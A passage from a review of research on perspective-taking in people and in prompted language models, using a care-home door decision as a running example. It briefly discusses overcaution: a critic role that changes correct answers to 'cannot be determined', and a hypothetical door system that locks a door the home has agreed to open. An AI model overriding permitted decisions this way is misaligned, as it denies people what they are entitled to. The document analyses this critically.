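Strangers' faces may provide too little information for perspective-taking to help, so in nine further experiments people predicted the tastes and opinions of someone they knew or had information about, often a romantic partner. Perspective-taking still didn't improve accuracy overall, though one experiment alone could have suggested that it did. In that experiment, people who took their partner's perspective predicted an average of 6.0 of 21 opinions exactly, against 4.9 in the control group. When the researchers used the same statements again, the perspective-takers got 4.0 right and the control group 4.6.

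Eyal and colleagues explain the result by separating bias from accuracy. Perspective-taking can make people rely less on their own view, but the guess about the other person that replaces it may be no more accurate. Couples often agree, so someone who stops assuming that their partner shares their opinions can become less accurate. Similarly, a stereotype about old age may be partly true, and ignoring it doesn't tell the new member of staff how steady this resident is on his feet.

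In the final experiment, learning the other person's views through conversation, which the researchers call getting perspective, improved people's accuracy, but only imagining those views did not. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review of research on how people read minds, describes getting perspective as the most widely effective method and adds that people seem largely unable to notice when they are using an effective one. This would explain why most people expected imagining to help.

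Epley warns in *Be Mindwise* that imagining the other side's viewpoint can also polarise opponents. In earlier negotiation experiments that Eyal and colleagues describe, people who took an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. The same could happen to the daughter and the care home if each imagined the other's motives instead of asking about them.

### Fairness

Concern for one person can make a decision less fair to others. Batson and colleagues (1995) tested this in two experiments in *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism*. In the first, participants acted as supervisors and assigned other people to tasks. In the second, with 30 people in each condition, participants learned about a patient, Sheri Summers, and could move her from a waiting list to a group receiving immediate help. Those who had imagined her feelings were significantly more likely to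 move her up than those who had stayed objective, most of whom left the list as it was.

In the first experiment, participants who favoured the person they felt for agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair and less moral. Empathy had given them a competing motive without changing their idea of fairness, so asking them directly about fairness could still expose the conflict. The comparison group had again been told to stay objective, so some of the difference may exist because detachment made people fairer than usual. People given no instruction might already be partial to Sheri Summers after reading her story.

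A similar pattern appeared in experiments with money. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, participants normally divided a sum about equally with another person. After seeing the recipient suffer, in a procedure designed to arouse empathy, they gave away over 70 per cent. The participants were giving up their own share, but a decider allocating a caretaker's time has no share to give, so any extra minutes for the resident at the door come from somebody else. Group loyalty can add to the imbalance. In the experiments in *Empathy-motivated helping*, the link between empathy and helping depended on whether the person in need belonged to the helper's own group, and within the group it varied with how similar the members seemed to one another.

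Perspective-taking can also correct people's bias in their own favour. In *As you would have them do unto you* (2003), Batson, Lishner and colleagues let participants assign themselves and another person to two tasks, one clearly more attractive. Imagining themselves in the other person's place did little to make participants give up the better task, but imagining the other person's feelings led more of them to do so. In a second experiment, participants began with an advantage over the other person, and imagining themselves in that person's place made them more willing to share. The golden rule may therefore work better when people can see that they have an advantage than when both start equal.

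Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, accept Bloom's point that empathy has a narrow focus, but reply that we can choose whom to imagine, so reason can direct our attention towards people we would otherwise neglect. They add that such concern supports a sense of justice. This is a reasonable answer to Batson's experiments on partiality, which directed empathy towards only one party. The experiments did not test what would have happened if participants had also imagined the other patients on the waiting list.

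Work from 2026 doesn't settle what perspective-taking instructions do, because it measures people's habits, which may work differently from an instruction they have just received. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied unusually altruistic people. In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026), 652 people chose among three ways of dividing 96 points between themselves and three others. The most equal division cost the chooser six points, worth 18 euro cents. Among people who habitually take others' perspectives, those who took longer to choose were slightly less generous, perhaps because they had time to notice the cost.

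### Perspective-taking in a group

People who deliberate together can hear each other's views as well as imagine them. Muradova (2021), in *Seeing the Other Side?*, argues that group deliberation can lead people to imagine other participants' experiences, and that this makes their political judgements more reflective. She draws on a laboratory experiment and on interviews and survey data from the Irish Citizens' Assembly, in which members of the public discussed political questions. In her account, the group has to contain a variety of viewpoints and mix factual argument with personal stories.

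A more reflective judgement is not necessarily more accurate about other people or fairer to them, so her findings don't fill the gaps in the other evidence. They do suggest a use for imagination that Eyal's experiments don't rule out. Someone who tries to picture another member's life may listen more closely and ask better questions, and so learn the perspective they couldn't get by imagining alone.

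Some classroom exercises also combine imagining other people's viewpoints with working together. Read and Douglas (2023), in *The Moral Permissibility of Perspective-Taking Interventions*, describe the Jigsaw Classroom, which schools in Austin, Texas, introduced during desegregation in the 1970s. Each student in a racially mixed group researches one part of a topic and teaches it to the others, and then everyone takes a test on the whole topic. Read and Douglas describe the method as very successful, but the students also spent hours relying on one another, so we can't attribute the success to imagination alone.

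### Why models may respond differently

Researchers have since copied Batson's wording into prompts for language models, but it may affect models quite differently. People spontaneously feel concern when they read a story about suffering, so an instruction adds little. A model's baseline answer depends on its training and the rest of the prompt. If that answer about the garden door never mentions the resident's distress, an imagine-other instruction could change far more than it does in people. The extra distress that imagine-self causes in people may have no counterpart in a model, even if the model writes distressed sentences.

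The reduction in prejudice is even less certain to carry over to models. The students in Galinsky and Moskowitz's second experiment stereotyped less because they attributed their own traits to the elderly man. A model told to write as if it were an old man could instead draw on common portrayals of old men in its training text and produce the stereotype in the first person.

A model might be more accurate than people when told to take someone's perspective. In Eyal's experiments, imagining another person's perspective didn't improve accuracy because it gave people no new information. A model's training data includes a lot about dementia, and the instruction could prompt it to use information that its baseline answer may leave out. It would still have no information about this resident's habits unless the care notes or the caretaker supplied it.

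Even without feelings, a model that has just written three vivid paragraphs about one patient may favour her simply because most of the text it is reading is about her. Or it might follow a stated rule about waiting lists more strictly than a person moved by her story would. An operator can find out which it does by running the same case several times, having the model imagine a different patient each time, and checking whether it puts whichever patient it imagined at the front of the list.

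## Imagining the people affected and then revising the answer

A model can draft an answer, imagine how the people affected would react, and then revise the draft in its own voice. Researchers have tried this and related methods on offensive text, questions that invite stereotypes, moral dilemmas and a bargaining game. The clearest improvements came on tasks that have little in common with the decision about the garden door.

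### Rewriting a comment for its readers

An early version was perspective-taking prompting, which Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Walking in Others’ Shoes*, designed to make chatbots write less toxic and less biased text. Once the model has written a first response, the method has three steps:

1. The model treats its response as a comment that will appear on a media platform, and names people from different demographic groups who might read it. The standard number is five.
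2. It imagines each reader's reaction, in either an imagine-other or an imagine-self variant. Both wordings follow Batson's instructions from 1997.
3. It revises the response once, using these reactions as feedback.

Xu and colleagues wanted the model to keep its own identity throughout, but their example of an imagine-self answer comes close to role adoption. It starts "As a young adult, reading this comment would likely make me feel offended".

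They tested the method on 1,604 opening phrases that had led the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to write something toxic. Each model completed every phrase 25 times, and a classifier scored the completions. The toxic fraction is the share it marked as toxic.

| Method | ChatGPT | GLM (a Chinese model) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a plain request to avoid toxic content | .0252 | .0576 |
| Self-correction without imagined readers | .0116 | .0191 |
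| Correction using scores from an outside toxicity detector | .0052 | .0125 |
| Imagine-other | .0026 | .0103 |
| Imagine-self | .0028 | .0113 |

With imagine-self, ChatGPT's toxic fraction fell from .0252 to .0028, or from about 25 texts per thousand to 3. Imagining readers reduced toxicity more than a plain instruction to avoid harm or a request that the model check its own work. But it also made the model write five sets of reactions before revising. Xu and colleagues did not test a version in which the model wrote as much about something else, so some of the benefit may come from the extra text.

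More imagining brought little further improvement, and with ten readers some scores got worse. Repeating the revision up to four times did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Combining the two variants lowered ChatGPT's toxic fraction to .0017, but the average score of the most toxic completion for each phrase was .0434, slightly worse than with imagine-other alone (.0414). Xu and colleagues suspect that a long conversation distracts the model from the revision.

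The results for bias are much harder to interpret. The main measure was how positive the texts about different groups were. With imagine-self, the average positivity of ChatGPT's texts about men and women rose from .27 to .80, and the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. But a model that praises everyone will show little difference between groups on this measure, even if it would otherwise use stereotypes. On a second measure, which compares the regard expressed for different groups, imagine-self did worse on race than plain self-correction. Human raters had also found little bias in the baseline texts, giving them 1.20 on a scale that starts at 1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the examples behind the bias scores may not show real bias, and that their debiasing results on three open models were mixed.

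Revised texts could also drift away from the prompt. One prompt quoted someone calling a presidential nominee "a dog", "a pig" and "a", leaving the model to complete the third item. After imagine-other, the model added "individual", which is inoffensive but no longer makes sense as a report of what the person said.

The study mainly measured tone. In the care home, the method might make a curt refusal kinder but still leave the door locked. Xu and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the main tests because its baseline answers contained so little toxicity, and newer models' answers probably contain even less.

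### Leaving out what a person does not know

In Xu's method, every imagined reader sees the whole comment, but people affected by a decision often know only part of the story. A year earlier, *Think Twice* had addressed that problem with SimToM, a method that cuts the story down to what one character knows. In one of its examples, a woman making a latte fills a cup with whole milk, and a colleague swaps it for oat milk without her noticing. A model given the full story will often answer "oat milk" when asked which milk she believes she served. SimToM uses one call to the model to cut the story down and a second call to answer the question. In the second call, the model cannot confuse her belief with the truth because the swap is missing from the text it receives.

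On ToMI, a set of similar stories with two possible answers to each question, GPT-4 got 25.5 per cent of the false-belief questions right without help, 74.25 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 87.75 per cent with SimToM. On another set, BigTOM, it scored 93.25 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 92 per cent with SimToM. When the researchers put both stages of SimToM into a single prompt for GPT-3.5, the method worked much less well, probably because the prompt still contained the facts hidden from the character.

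The door system could use SimToM to predict how the resident will behave. But it should not base its decision on his version of events, because it would then open the door even though nobody is free to go with him, a fact his version leaves out. A further call has to combine the prediction with all the facts.

### Opposed viewpoints with a neutral one

*Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced Multi-Persona Thinking, a method in which the model speaks as other people but drops those personas before it gives its final answer. For a question about a grandfather and his grandson, the model answers once as each of them and once as a neutral member of the general public. In each of three rounds, every persona then reads all three answers and revises its own. Finally, the model reads the last set of answers without any persona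 and gives its own. One question takes 3 + (3 × 3) + 1 = 13 model calls.

Most of the tests used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab with an app, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. Half the questions leave out the information needed, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half supply it, for example by adding that the grandson was struggling with the app.

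Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and bias separately. For questions that don't give enough information to answer, the bias score is (s − c) / n, where s is the number of stereotyped answers, c the number of answers that reverse the stereotype, and n the number of questions. A model that gave 30 of each in 100 questions would score 0, even though it guessed 60 times when it should have declined to answer. A low bias score is therefore a good result only if accuracy is also high. The figures below average the two halves of the benchmark, for a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.1.

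| Method | Accuracy, 8B model | Bias, 8B model | Accuracy, 70B model | Bias, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | .074 | 89.3% | .031 |
| Plain instruction to avoid bias | 75.1% | .078 | 83.2% | .014 |
| Both groups' viewpoints in one prompt | 69.8% | .083 | 74.1% | .014 |
| Several baseline answers and a majority vote | 77.4% | .076 | 92.7% | .030 |
| Debate without assigned identities | 83.2% | .076 | 90.4% | .009 |
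| Multi-Persona Thinking | 89.1% | .058 | 92.8% | .005 |

The simplest version, a single prompt telling the model to think from both groups' perspectives, made both models less accurate. The larger model's accuracy on questions that contained the answer fell from 86.8 to 68.3 per cent. The prompt probably made the model avoid stereotypes so strongly that it stopped using plain evidence.

The full method did much better, but it helped the weaker model most. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the smaller Llama and by 3.5 on the larger one, where it did not differ significantly from a majority vote among baseline answers. The reduction in bias on the larger model is more impressive, since voting barely reduced it. In a smaller test of 880 questions on GPT-3.5, bias fell from .058 to .014 while accuracy stayed about the same.

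The two groups' viewpoints may not have produced the improvement. When Chen and colleagues removed the neutral persona, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.0 to 77.8 per cent, below the 83.2 per cent it reached when debating without any identities. Removing a persona also left two speakers instead of three, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it suggests that hearing from two opposed parties is of limited use unless someone with no stake in the matter also takes part. If the door system wrote only the resident's and the daughter's views, it would be using the weaker version, which has no neutral party.

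Chen and colleagues also used the StereoSet benchmark, which they adapted so that "unknown" was always the right answer. The smaller Llama's accuracy rose from 23.8 to 60.7 per cent. The gain could reflect better judgement or greater caution, because a model that always answered "unknown" would score 100 per cent. The answerable half of BBQ is a better check, and there the method changed accuracy only slightly, from 90.0 to 87.6 per cent on the smaller model and from 86.8 to 87.1 per cent on the larger.

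### Moral verdicts

A stakeholder prompt can help only if the model's ordinary answers leave something out, and they often do. *MOREBENCH* (2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, for which experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria of good reasoning. Across 14 models, the reasoning met between 32 and 69 per cent of the criteria on identifying relevant considerations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, overlooked the patients in a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance.

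Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether a stakeholder prompt improves the verdict itself. They asked two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo, to follow one of six reasoning prompts and then choose between two moral judgements, such as supporting or opposing an action. The stakeholder prompt told the model to consider how each action would affect the people involved. Averaged over four sets of moral questions, it did about as well as a prompt to reason step by step. A prompt to reason from basic premises and definitions did best.

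This is the most direct evidence on the stakeholder instruction, and it gives no sign that thinking about the people affected improves a verdict more than thinking carefully in general. One reason may be that one of the four question sets, with 3,536 cases, was about fixed moral rules, where listing the people affected probably adds little. Answers were also scored against the dataset's labels, and the people who apply the labels can overlook a stakeholder too.

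Chakraborty and colleagues tested only the best of the six prompts on all twelve models. That prompt raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over answering without any reasoning, while an open request to give reasons first raised it by 3.6. The stakeholder prompt's effect is unknown for the larger models, some of which were better at using structured prompts.

### A critic in place of a stakeholder

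A model can also revise its answer after playing a critic who has no stake in the decision. In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues had six models draft an answer as a helpful assistant, then switch to the role of evaluator and approve or correct the draft. The evaluator used legal theory in one version, ethical theory in another and psychological theory in a third. In a fourth, it reflected on the draft without any of these theories, which shows how much of any change comes from taking a second look.

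On 1,100 BBQ questions, the ethical critic did better than simple reflection for two models and worse for the other four. The psychological critic, which looked for biases in the reasoning, had the most uneven effects. It raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 27B by 6.1 points on questions about common misconceptions and lowered it by 6.1 points on BBQ. In one case, the text described an unemployed neighbour with low vision and a neighbour with glasses who worked as an engineer at a technology company. The question was which of them worked as a developer. The draft answer was the engineer, a sensible choice, but the critic changed it to "cannot be determined" on the grounds that engineers are not always developers.

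The theories were more useful for refusing harmful requests. After revision, DeepSeek-V3 complied with 9 per cent of such requests under the ethical critic and 26 per cent under simple reflection, and the ethical critic did better on all six models. These final rates are a fairer comparison than the improvement within each run, because the ethical critic had far more to correct. DeepSeek's drafts complied with 73 per cent of requests when the prompt announced an ethical critic and only 32 per cent when it announced simple reflection.

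Imagining a stakeholder could cause the same kind of overcorrection. Suppose the care notes record that the resident walks safely on his own and the home has agreed to let him. If the door system correctly decides to open the door, but then imagines the daughter's fear and locks it, the revision would be wrong even though it would seem considerate.

### Agents that bargain

In all these tests the models produced text or picked an option. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had models act instead, by playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. In this version a refusal led to another round, and neither player got anything if they failed to agree within five rounds.

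The researchers gave each agent a greedy, fair or selfless disposition. Under four of the five conditions, the agent reasoned before acting, either step by step, about its own beliefs, desires and intentions, about the other player's, or about both. In the fifth, a control, it didn't reason at all. Nine pairings of dispositions, five conditions, six models and ten repetitions made 2,700 games. The researchers measured how far each agent's behaviour was from what they expected of a person with that disposition. For example, they expected a fair proposer to keep half the money and a greedy one to keep at least 70 per cent.

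Proposers who thought about the other player came closer to these norms than proposers who reasoned step by step, by 0.164 on the study's scale, but proposers who did not reason at all also came closer than the step-by-step group, by 0.140. Most of the apparent benefit of thinking about the other player therefore comes from comparing it with step-by-step reasoning, which did worst. For responders, thinking about the proposer made no significant difference to acceptances or refusals. Thinking about both players brought acceptances closer to the norm but made refusals less appropriate. When Yadav and colleagues reanalysed the data to account for the games not being independent, most of the effects of reasoning did not hold up.

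The scoring also had little to do with fairness, because a greedy agent that offered an equal split counted as a failure. Working out what the other player wants can help a greedy agent as well as a fair one, and Yadav and colleagues warn that people could use this ability for manipulation. The agents in this experiment did act on what they inferred about another party, but they were not told to consider the interests of someone their choice affects. None of the other experiments here combines that instruction with real or simulated actions.

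### What developers ask of their models

Developers can also build some of this imagining into a model's training, and a role instruction may then add less. Xu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training ChatGPT on 800 of its own successful revisions. After that, its answers were somewhat less toxic even when it was not asked to imagine any readers.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. This exercise covers the people asking, who are often not the people a decision affects. The constitution also asks Claude to take seriously the perspective of those who would object to its conduct, and it mentions the golden rule and the veil of ignorance as helpful ideals. These passages leave Claude to work out how to apply these ideas. The 2025 editions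 of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to describe significant views fairly when a topic has several, which it can do without imagining anyone's situation.

### A fair test

To test whether imagining stakeholders improves decisions, an experimenter would have to give the same model the same cases under at least five conditions.

| Condition | Instruction for the care home | What the comparison checks |
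|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None beyond the facts of the case | Whether the stakeholder instruction changes anything |
| Equally long reasoning | "Work through this decision step by step in three paragraphs. Then decide." | Whether any extra reasoning would have done as well |
| Plain instruction to avoid harm | "Take care not to harm anyone. Then decide." | Whether a reminder about harm is enough |
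| Irrelevant role | "Describe how three passengers on a delayed train see their morning and what each feels. Then decide." | Whether imagining anybody at all has the same effect |
| Stakeholder instruction | "Describe how the resident, his daughter and the caretaker see the locked door and what each feels. Then decide." | This is the instruction under test |

Chen and colleagues come closest to this design, with a baseline, a plain instruction to avoid bias, and comparisons that use a similar amount of computing. Chakraborty and colleagues compare stakeholder analysis with another reasoning prompt on moral questions. Neither study includes an irrelevant role. A sixth condition would also be useful, in which the experimenter gives the model, in plain sentences, any facts that came up in the imagined viewpoints. If that works equally well, the viewpoints helped only by bringing in those facts.

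The test cases should include some in which the baseline neglects a person whose interests should change the decision, and others in which the baseline is already right. Without the second kind, an instruction that only makes the model more hesitant could look like an improvement. Experts in the field should agree beforehand on which decisions are acceptable in each case, and graders should not know which instruction the model received.

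Grading the reasoning alone would favour the stakeholder instruction, because longer answers have more chances to mention whatever the graders are looking for. *MOREBENCH* corrects for length in a stricter version of its score, which multiplies the ordinary score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. A model that scored 0.6 with 2,000 characters would drop to 0.3, below one that scored 0.4 with 1,000. This correction is severe and could lower a model's score for describing a third person who matters. Grading the decision instead avoids the bias towards longer answers.

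The test would have to be large. Suppose the baseline produces acceptable decisions in 80 per cent of cases and the stakeholder instruction raises this to 85 per cent. With separate cases for each condition, an experimenter would need about 900 per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Using the same cases in both conditions would usually reduce that number, but running 90 cases ten times each would not be equivalent to running 900 different cases.

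The test should also require the model to act, because otherwise a model could score well by writing a sympathetic paragraph about the resident without ever paging anyone. In a simulated care home, the model could control the door and the caretaker's pager, and the experimenter would record what it did with them and how long the resident waited.

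## Answering in the role of one of the parties

When a model answers as the daughter, it gives her verdict as well as her reasons. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* measures most clearly how far taking a role shifts a moral judgement, because models judged the same disputes as an observer, as the person telling the story and as that person's opponent.

The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The researchers picked 131 relationship disputes on which human judges had split evenly between blaming the narrator and blaming the other side. GPT-4o rewrote each one in the narrator's voice, in about 200 words. The models then scored each dispute from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are strongly to blame), with 3 corresponding to the human judges' even split.

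| Model | As an observer | As the narrator | As the opponent | Narrator minus opponent | Average of the two parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.72 | 3.30 | 1.82 | 1.48 | 2.56 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 2.71 | 3.83 | 2.28 | 1.55 | 3.06 |

Both models shifted blame away from whichever party they were playing. Changing the role moved the average verdict by about 1.5 points on a scale that spans 4 points, although the facts stayed the same. Reversing the order of the two possible answers moved GPT-4o's average by only 0.13 and LLaMA's by 0.34. When playing the opponent, the models blamed the narrator even though they had only the narrator's account.

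Averaging the scores from both roles cancels the partiality only if the roles shift the score equally in opposite directions, and here they didn't. Playing the narrator raised GPT-4o's score by 0.58 and playing the opponent lowered it by 0.90, so the average was 0.16 below the observer's score. For LLaMA, the narrator role raised the score by 1.12 and the opponent role lowered it by 0.43, so the average was 0.35 above the observer's.

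Those gaps are only slightly larger than the effect of reordering the answers, so they are a minor problem. Averaging is a bigger problem because it hides the difference between cases. The answers from the two roles may be 5 and 1 when both people in a dispute have a point, and also when one person is plainly at fault and denies it. The average is 3 both times, but an observer ought to score the two disputes differently.

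The observer was an imperfect baseline because its prompt described it as "impartial" and the scores are averages over 100 randomly chosen personas. The study also used disputes on which people disagree, which leaves a judge more room to favor one side. A role may matter much less when one party has clearly done wrong. The researchers had no verdicts from real people in the parties' positions, so they could not tell whether the models were more partial than a real narrator and opponent would be.

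Even so, the result limits what an operator can learn from a verdict given in a role. If the door system answers as the daughter that the door should be locked, the operator could have guessed that from the instruction, though the reasons it gives may still be new.

### Traits that come with the role

A role instruction often describes a person as well as a position in the dispute. "You are the resident's daughter, a conscientious woman of 50" adds an age, a gender and a personality. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* tested such traits on four models, using 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. These personas judged the disputes as observers.

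Political ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least, and authoritarian-right personas most. Older personas blamed the narrator somewhat more than younger ones did, and male personas more than female or non-binary ones. Social class made no significant difference. In three of the four models, every group's average stayed below 3, so these traits changed how much the model blamed the narrator but not which side it blamed more. The average did rise above 3 when the model played the narrator.

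Some of these effects were built into the persona descriptions. The description of a persona low in agreeableness included the words "immorality" and "selfishness". Descriptions of high openness mentioned liberal views and those of low openness mentioned conservative ones, so the effect of openness is partly an effect of politics. The model was also instructed to let every aspect of its identity show in its judgement. Highly conscientious personas assigned more blame, so an operator who calls the daughter "conscientious" may partly determine the verdict.

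Operators can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because adding a persona shifted the models' scores in different directions. GPT-4o scored 2.86 without a persona, which was higher than its score for any persona group, while LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3 scored higher with a persona.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested whether such differences come from the persona or just from rewording the prompt. They gave seven models 192 personas: 162 identities such as "nurse" or "gay person", and 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant". Results with the paraphrases stayed close to those without a persona, while results with the identities varied much more. Averaged over three sets of questions, GPT-3.5 was 20.8 percentage points more accurate with its best persona than with its worst. For GPT-4 the gap was 4.6 points, so stronger models may be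 less sensitive to personas. All seven models are now old, and the study measured accuracy, bias and attitudes, not verdicts on moral dilemmas.

One of its results does bear on partiality. Eighteen of the personas belonged to groups that appear in the BBQ questions about stereotypes. When the text didn't contain the answer, these personas named a member of their own group more often than the average persona did, by 13.2 points on neutral or favourable questions and 6.2 points on unfavourable ones. Having the group's name in the prompt probably explains some of the increase, but that alone should have raised both figures about equally, so the 7-point difference between them looks like favouritism.

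When the text did contain the answer, the personas' accuracy on questions about their own group was within about 1.5 points of the average. A role seems to influence answers most when the text lacks the relevant facts. If the care notes don't record how steady the resident is on his feet, a simulated daughter is likely to imagine him falling, while a simulated resident is likely to imagine himself walking well. An operator can reduce this influence by adding the missing fact.

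### Priorities that come with a job

Giving a model a job title can also give it the priorities of that job, especially when the prompt describes the working conditions. *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (Harada, 2026) varied two parts of such a description separately. GPT-5.2 Pro played an emergency doctor who was either busy or had time, and who put either safety or efficiency first. The model handled 28 invented cases twice under each of the four combinations, for a total of 224 runs.

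The busy, efficient doctor proposed an average of 1.95 tests per patient, and the unhurried, safety-first doctor proposed 4.32. In four of the cases, a quick treatment was dangerous unless the doctor first ruled something out. For example, one patient with chest pain might have had a tear in the body's main artery, which makes anti-clotting drugs dangerous. The busy, efficient doctor made the error of treating without first ruling out the danger in all eight of its runs on these cases, while the other three versions never made it in their combined 24 runs.

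Neither time pressure nor efficiency caused an error on its own, so an operator who tested each phrase separately would have approved both. The result comes from only four trap cases and one model. There was also no run without a persona, so the experiment can't show whether playing a doctor helped or hurt. The prompts stated the priorities openly, and the model may simply have followed them.

The same could happen with "you are the only caretaker on a busy shift, and breakfast must start on time". The instruction invites the model to imagine the caretaker's morning, but it also gives the model a deadline. If the door stays locked, the operator can't tell whether her viewpoint or the deadline was responsible. It would be safer to put the staffing and the breakfast time in the facts of the case, which the model reads in every role.

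### Acting as someone and judging them from outside

A model might also answer differently just because the prompt says "you". Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting in the third person their prompts that placed models in the position of a video-game android. In the scene, a robotics expert hands an android a gun and offers information that could prevent harm to people, on condition that the android shoots another android. The original prompt began "You are an android", while the third-person version described what "an android" faced and asked which option the model preferred.

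Seven models answered five versions of the scene, from plain text to the full game, which gave 35 comparisons between answering as the android and answering as an outsider. After correction for multiple comparisons, 13 showed a significant difference. The third-person wording made shooting more common in five of these and less common in eight. On the plain-text version, Gemma 3 27B chose to shoot in 38.1 per cent of runs as the android and 91.5 per cent as an outsider, while OpenAI's o3 chose to shoot in 87.3 per cent as the android and 50.0 per cent as an outsider.

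Not every model shot less often in the first person, so playing an android doesn't seem to make models partial to androids. The results are probably mixed because this android is not a party to a dispute. It loses nothing by either choice, and it has a mission to protect people as well as a possible sympathy for its own kind. The narrators and opponents in the Reddit disputes each had blame to avoid. A role's effect is probably more predictable when the role comes with a clear interest in the outcome, as the daughter's does. The new wording also asked for a preference instead of a choice, which could account for some of the differences.

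A model's verdict can depend on how the story is told, even when the model isn't given a role. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 disputes from the same Reddit forum, then judge altered versions. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were simply asked the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent. Of the two retellings, the third-person version, which called the narrator "the main person", changed the most verdicts. In both, the models blamed one side less often and both or neither more often. The retellings also removed the forum's jargon, so the change of viewpoint may not explain the whole difference.

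An operator who compares a role's verdict with an observer's should base both on the same neutral account of the facts. Otherwise, part of the difference between the verdicts could come from how the facts were narrated.

### Roles that belong to somebody else

In all the role experiments above, the prompt assigned the model a role, as "you are the resident's daughter" would in the care home case. A case can also name the person who will decide ("the decision rests with the daughter"), and a conversation can reveal who the user is, as when she mentions driving over to see her father. Only the first is a role instruction, but all three could affect the answer.

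*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how the values models choose vary with the decision-maker named in the case. Eleven models read 208 invented cases about rare diseases and chose between two defensible options, each of which served a different value, such as the patient's autonomy or the fair use of resources. The researchers sorted the cases by whether a committee, a medical team or an individual had to decide. The type of decision-maker was more strongly associated with the values chosen (Cramér's V of 0.504, on a scale from 0 to 1) than the patient's age or the choice of model was.

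For OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that favoured autonomy were 5.71 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. At that ratio, a model that chose autonomy in 30 of 100 cases decided by a committee would choose it in about 71 of 100 decided by an individual. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias.

The experiment can't establish such a bias, because committees and individuals faced different dilemmas. Among the GPT models' answers to cases with a fairness option, 324 involved a committee and only 6 involved an individual. A model that chose at random would therefore have picked fairness often in committee cases and hardly ever in individual ones, and this alone would produce an association. The odds for autonomy have a related problem, because autonomy probably competed more often in committee cases with fairness, the value that every model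 chose most. A proper test would keep the case the same and change only "the committee must decide" to "the daughter must decide".

The evidence on users is better because the researchers kept the question the same. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) is based on 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the first four messages, the user discussed work in one of 20 occupations, such as judge, social worker or debt collector, without expressing a moral view. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong one of ten acts was, from 0 to 100. The acts included killing, deceiving, cheating and breaking the law.

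The user's occupation affected both models' ratings of every act. Between the occupations that received the most lenient and the harshest ratings for breaking the law, the average differed by 36.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 21.7 for Gemini. Ratings often reflected the user's likely concerns. GPT-4.1 mini rated cheating as most wrong when the user was a casino pit boss, and it was more lenient about breaking the law with a community organiser than with a debt collector. Ratings for killing had less room to vary, and Gemini's were close to 100 for every occupation.

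Fourie and colleagues gave the user an occupation in every condition. When they tried a generic opening, the models still assumed that the user had some profession. The ratings therefore show differences between users, but not which ratings are closest to those the model would give an unknown person. A door system that has been chatting with a caretaker about her shift may judge a locked door differently from one that has been chatting with the daughter. An operator can avoid this by submitting the facts in a fresh run that doesn't include the conversation.

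The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, react to the user's role in the same way. Neither model used reasoning, which the researchers had turned off in Gemini. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models with reasoning on and off, and some of its scenarios differ only in demographic details. But those details are part of the scenario, so they don't test what a model infers about its user.

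Reasoning models may also be affected. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them on changes to the prompt's format, such as moving the same instructions to the system prompt, and 19.4 per cent of verdicts changed. Despite their long reasoning, these models were still influenced by features of the prompt that were irrelevant to the dispute, and a user's occupation could be another such feature.

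### Why a role can change more than the considerations in view

If assigning a model a role changes its decision while the facts and interests it considers stay the same, the role may have changed the character who is answering, as Marks and colleagues' account suggests. Researchers have looked for signs of such a change inside models.

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, from which it computes the next word. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied three open models playing 275 roles. The researchers averaged the activations from each role's answers to give the role a position they could compare with the others. The main difference between positions was how closely a role resembled the Assistant, the model's default character. A consultant was close to the Assistant and a ghost was far away.

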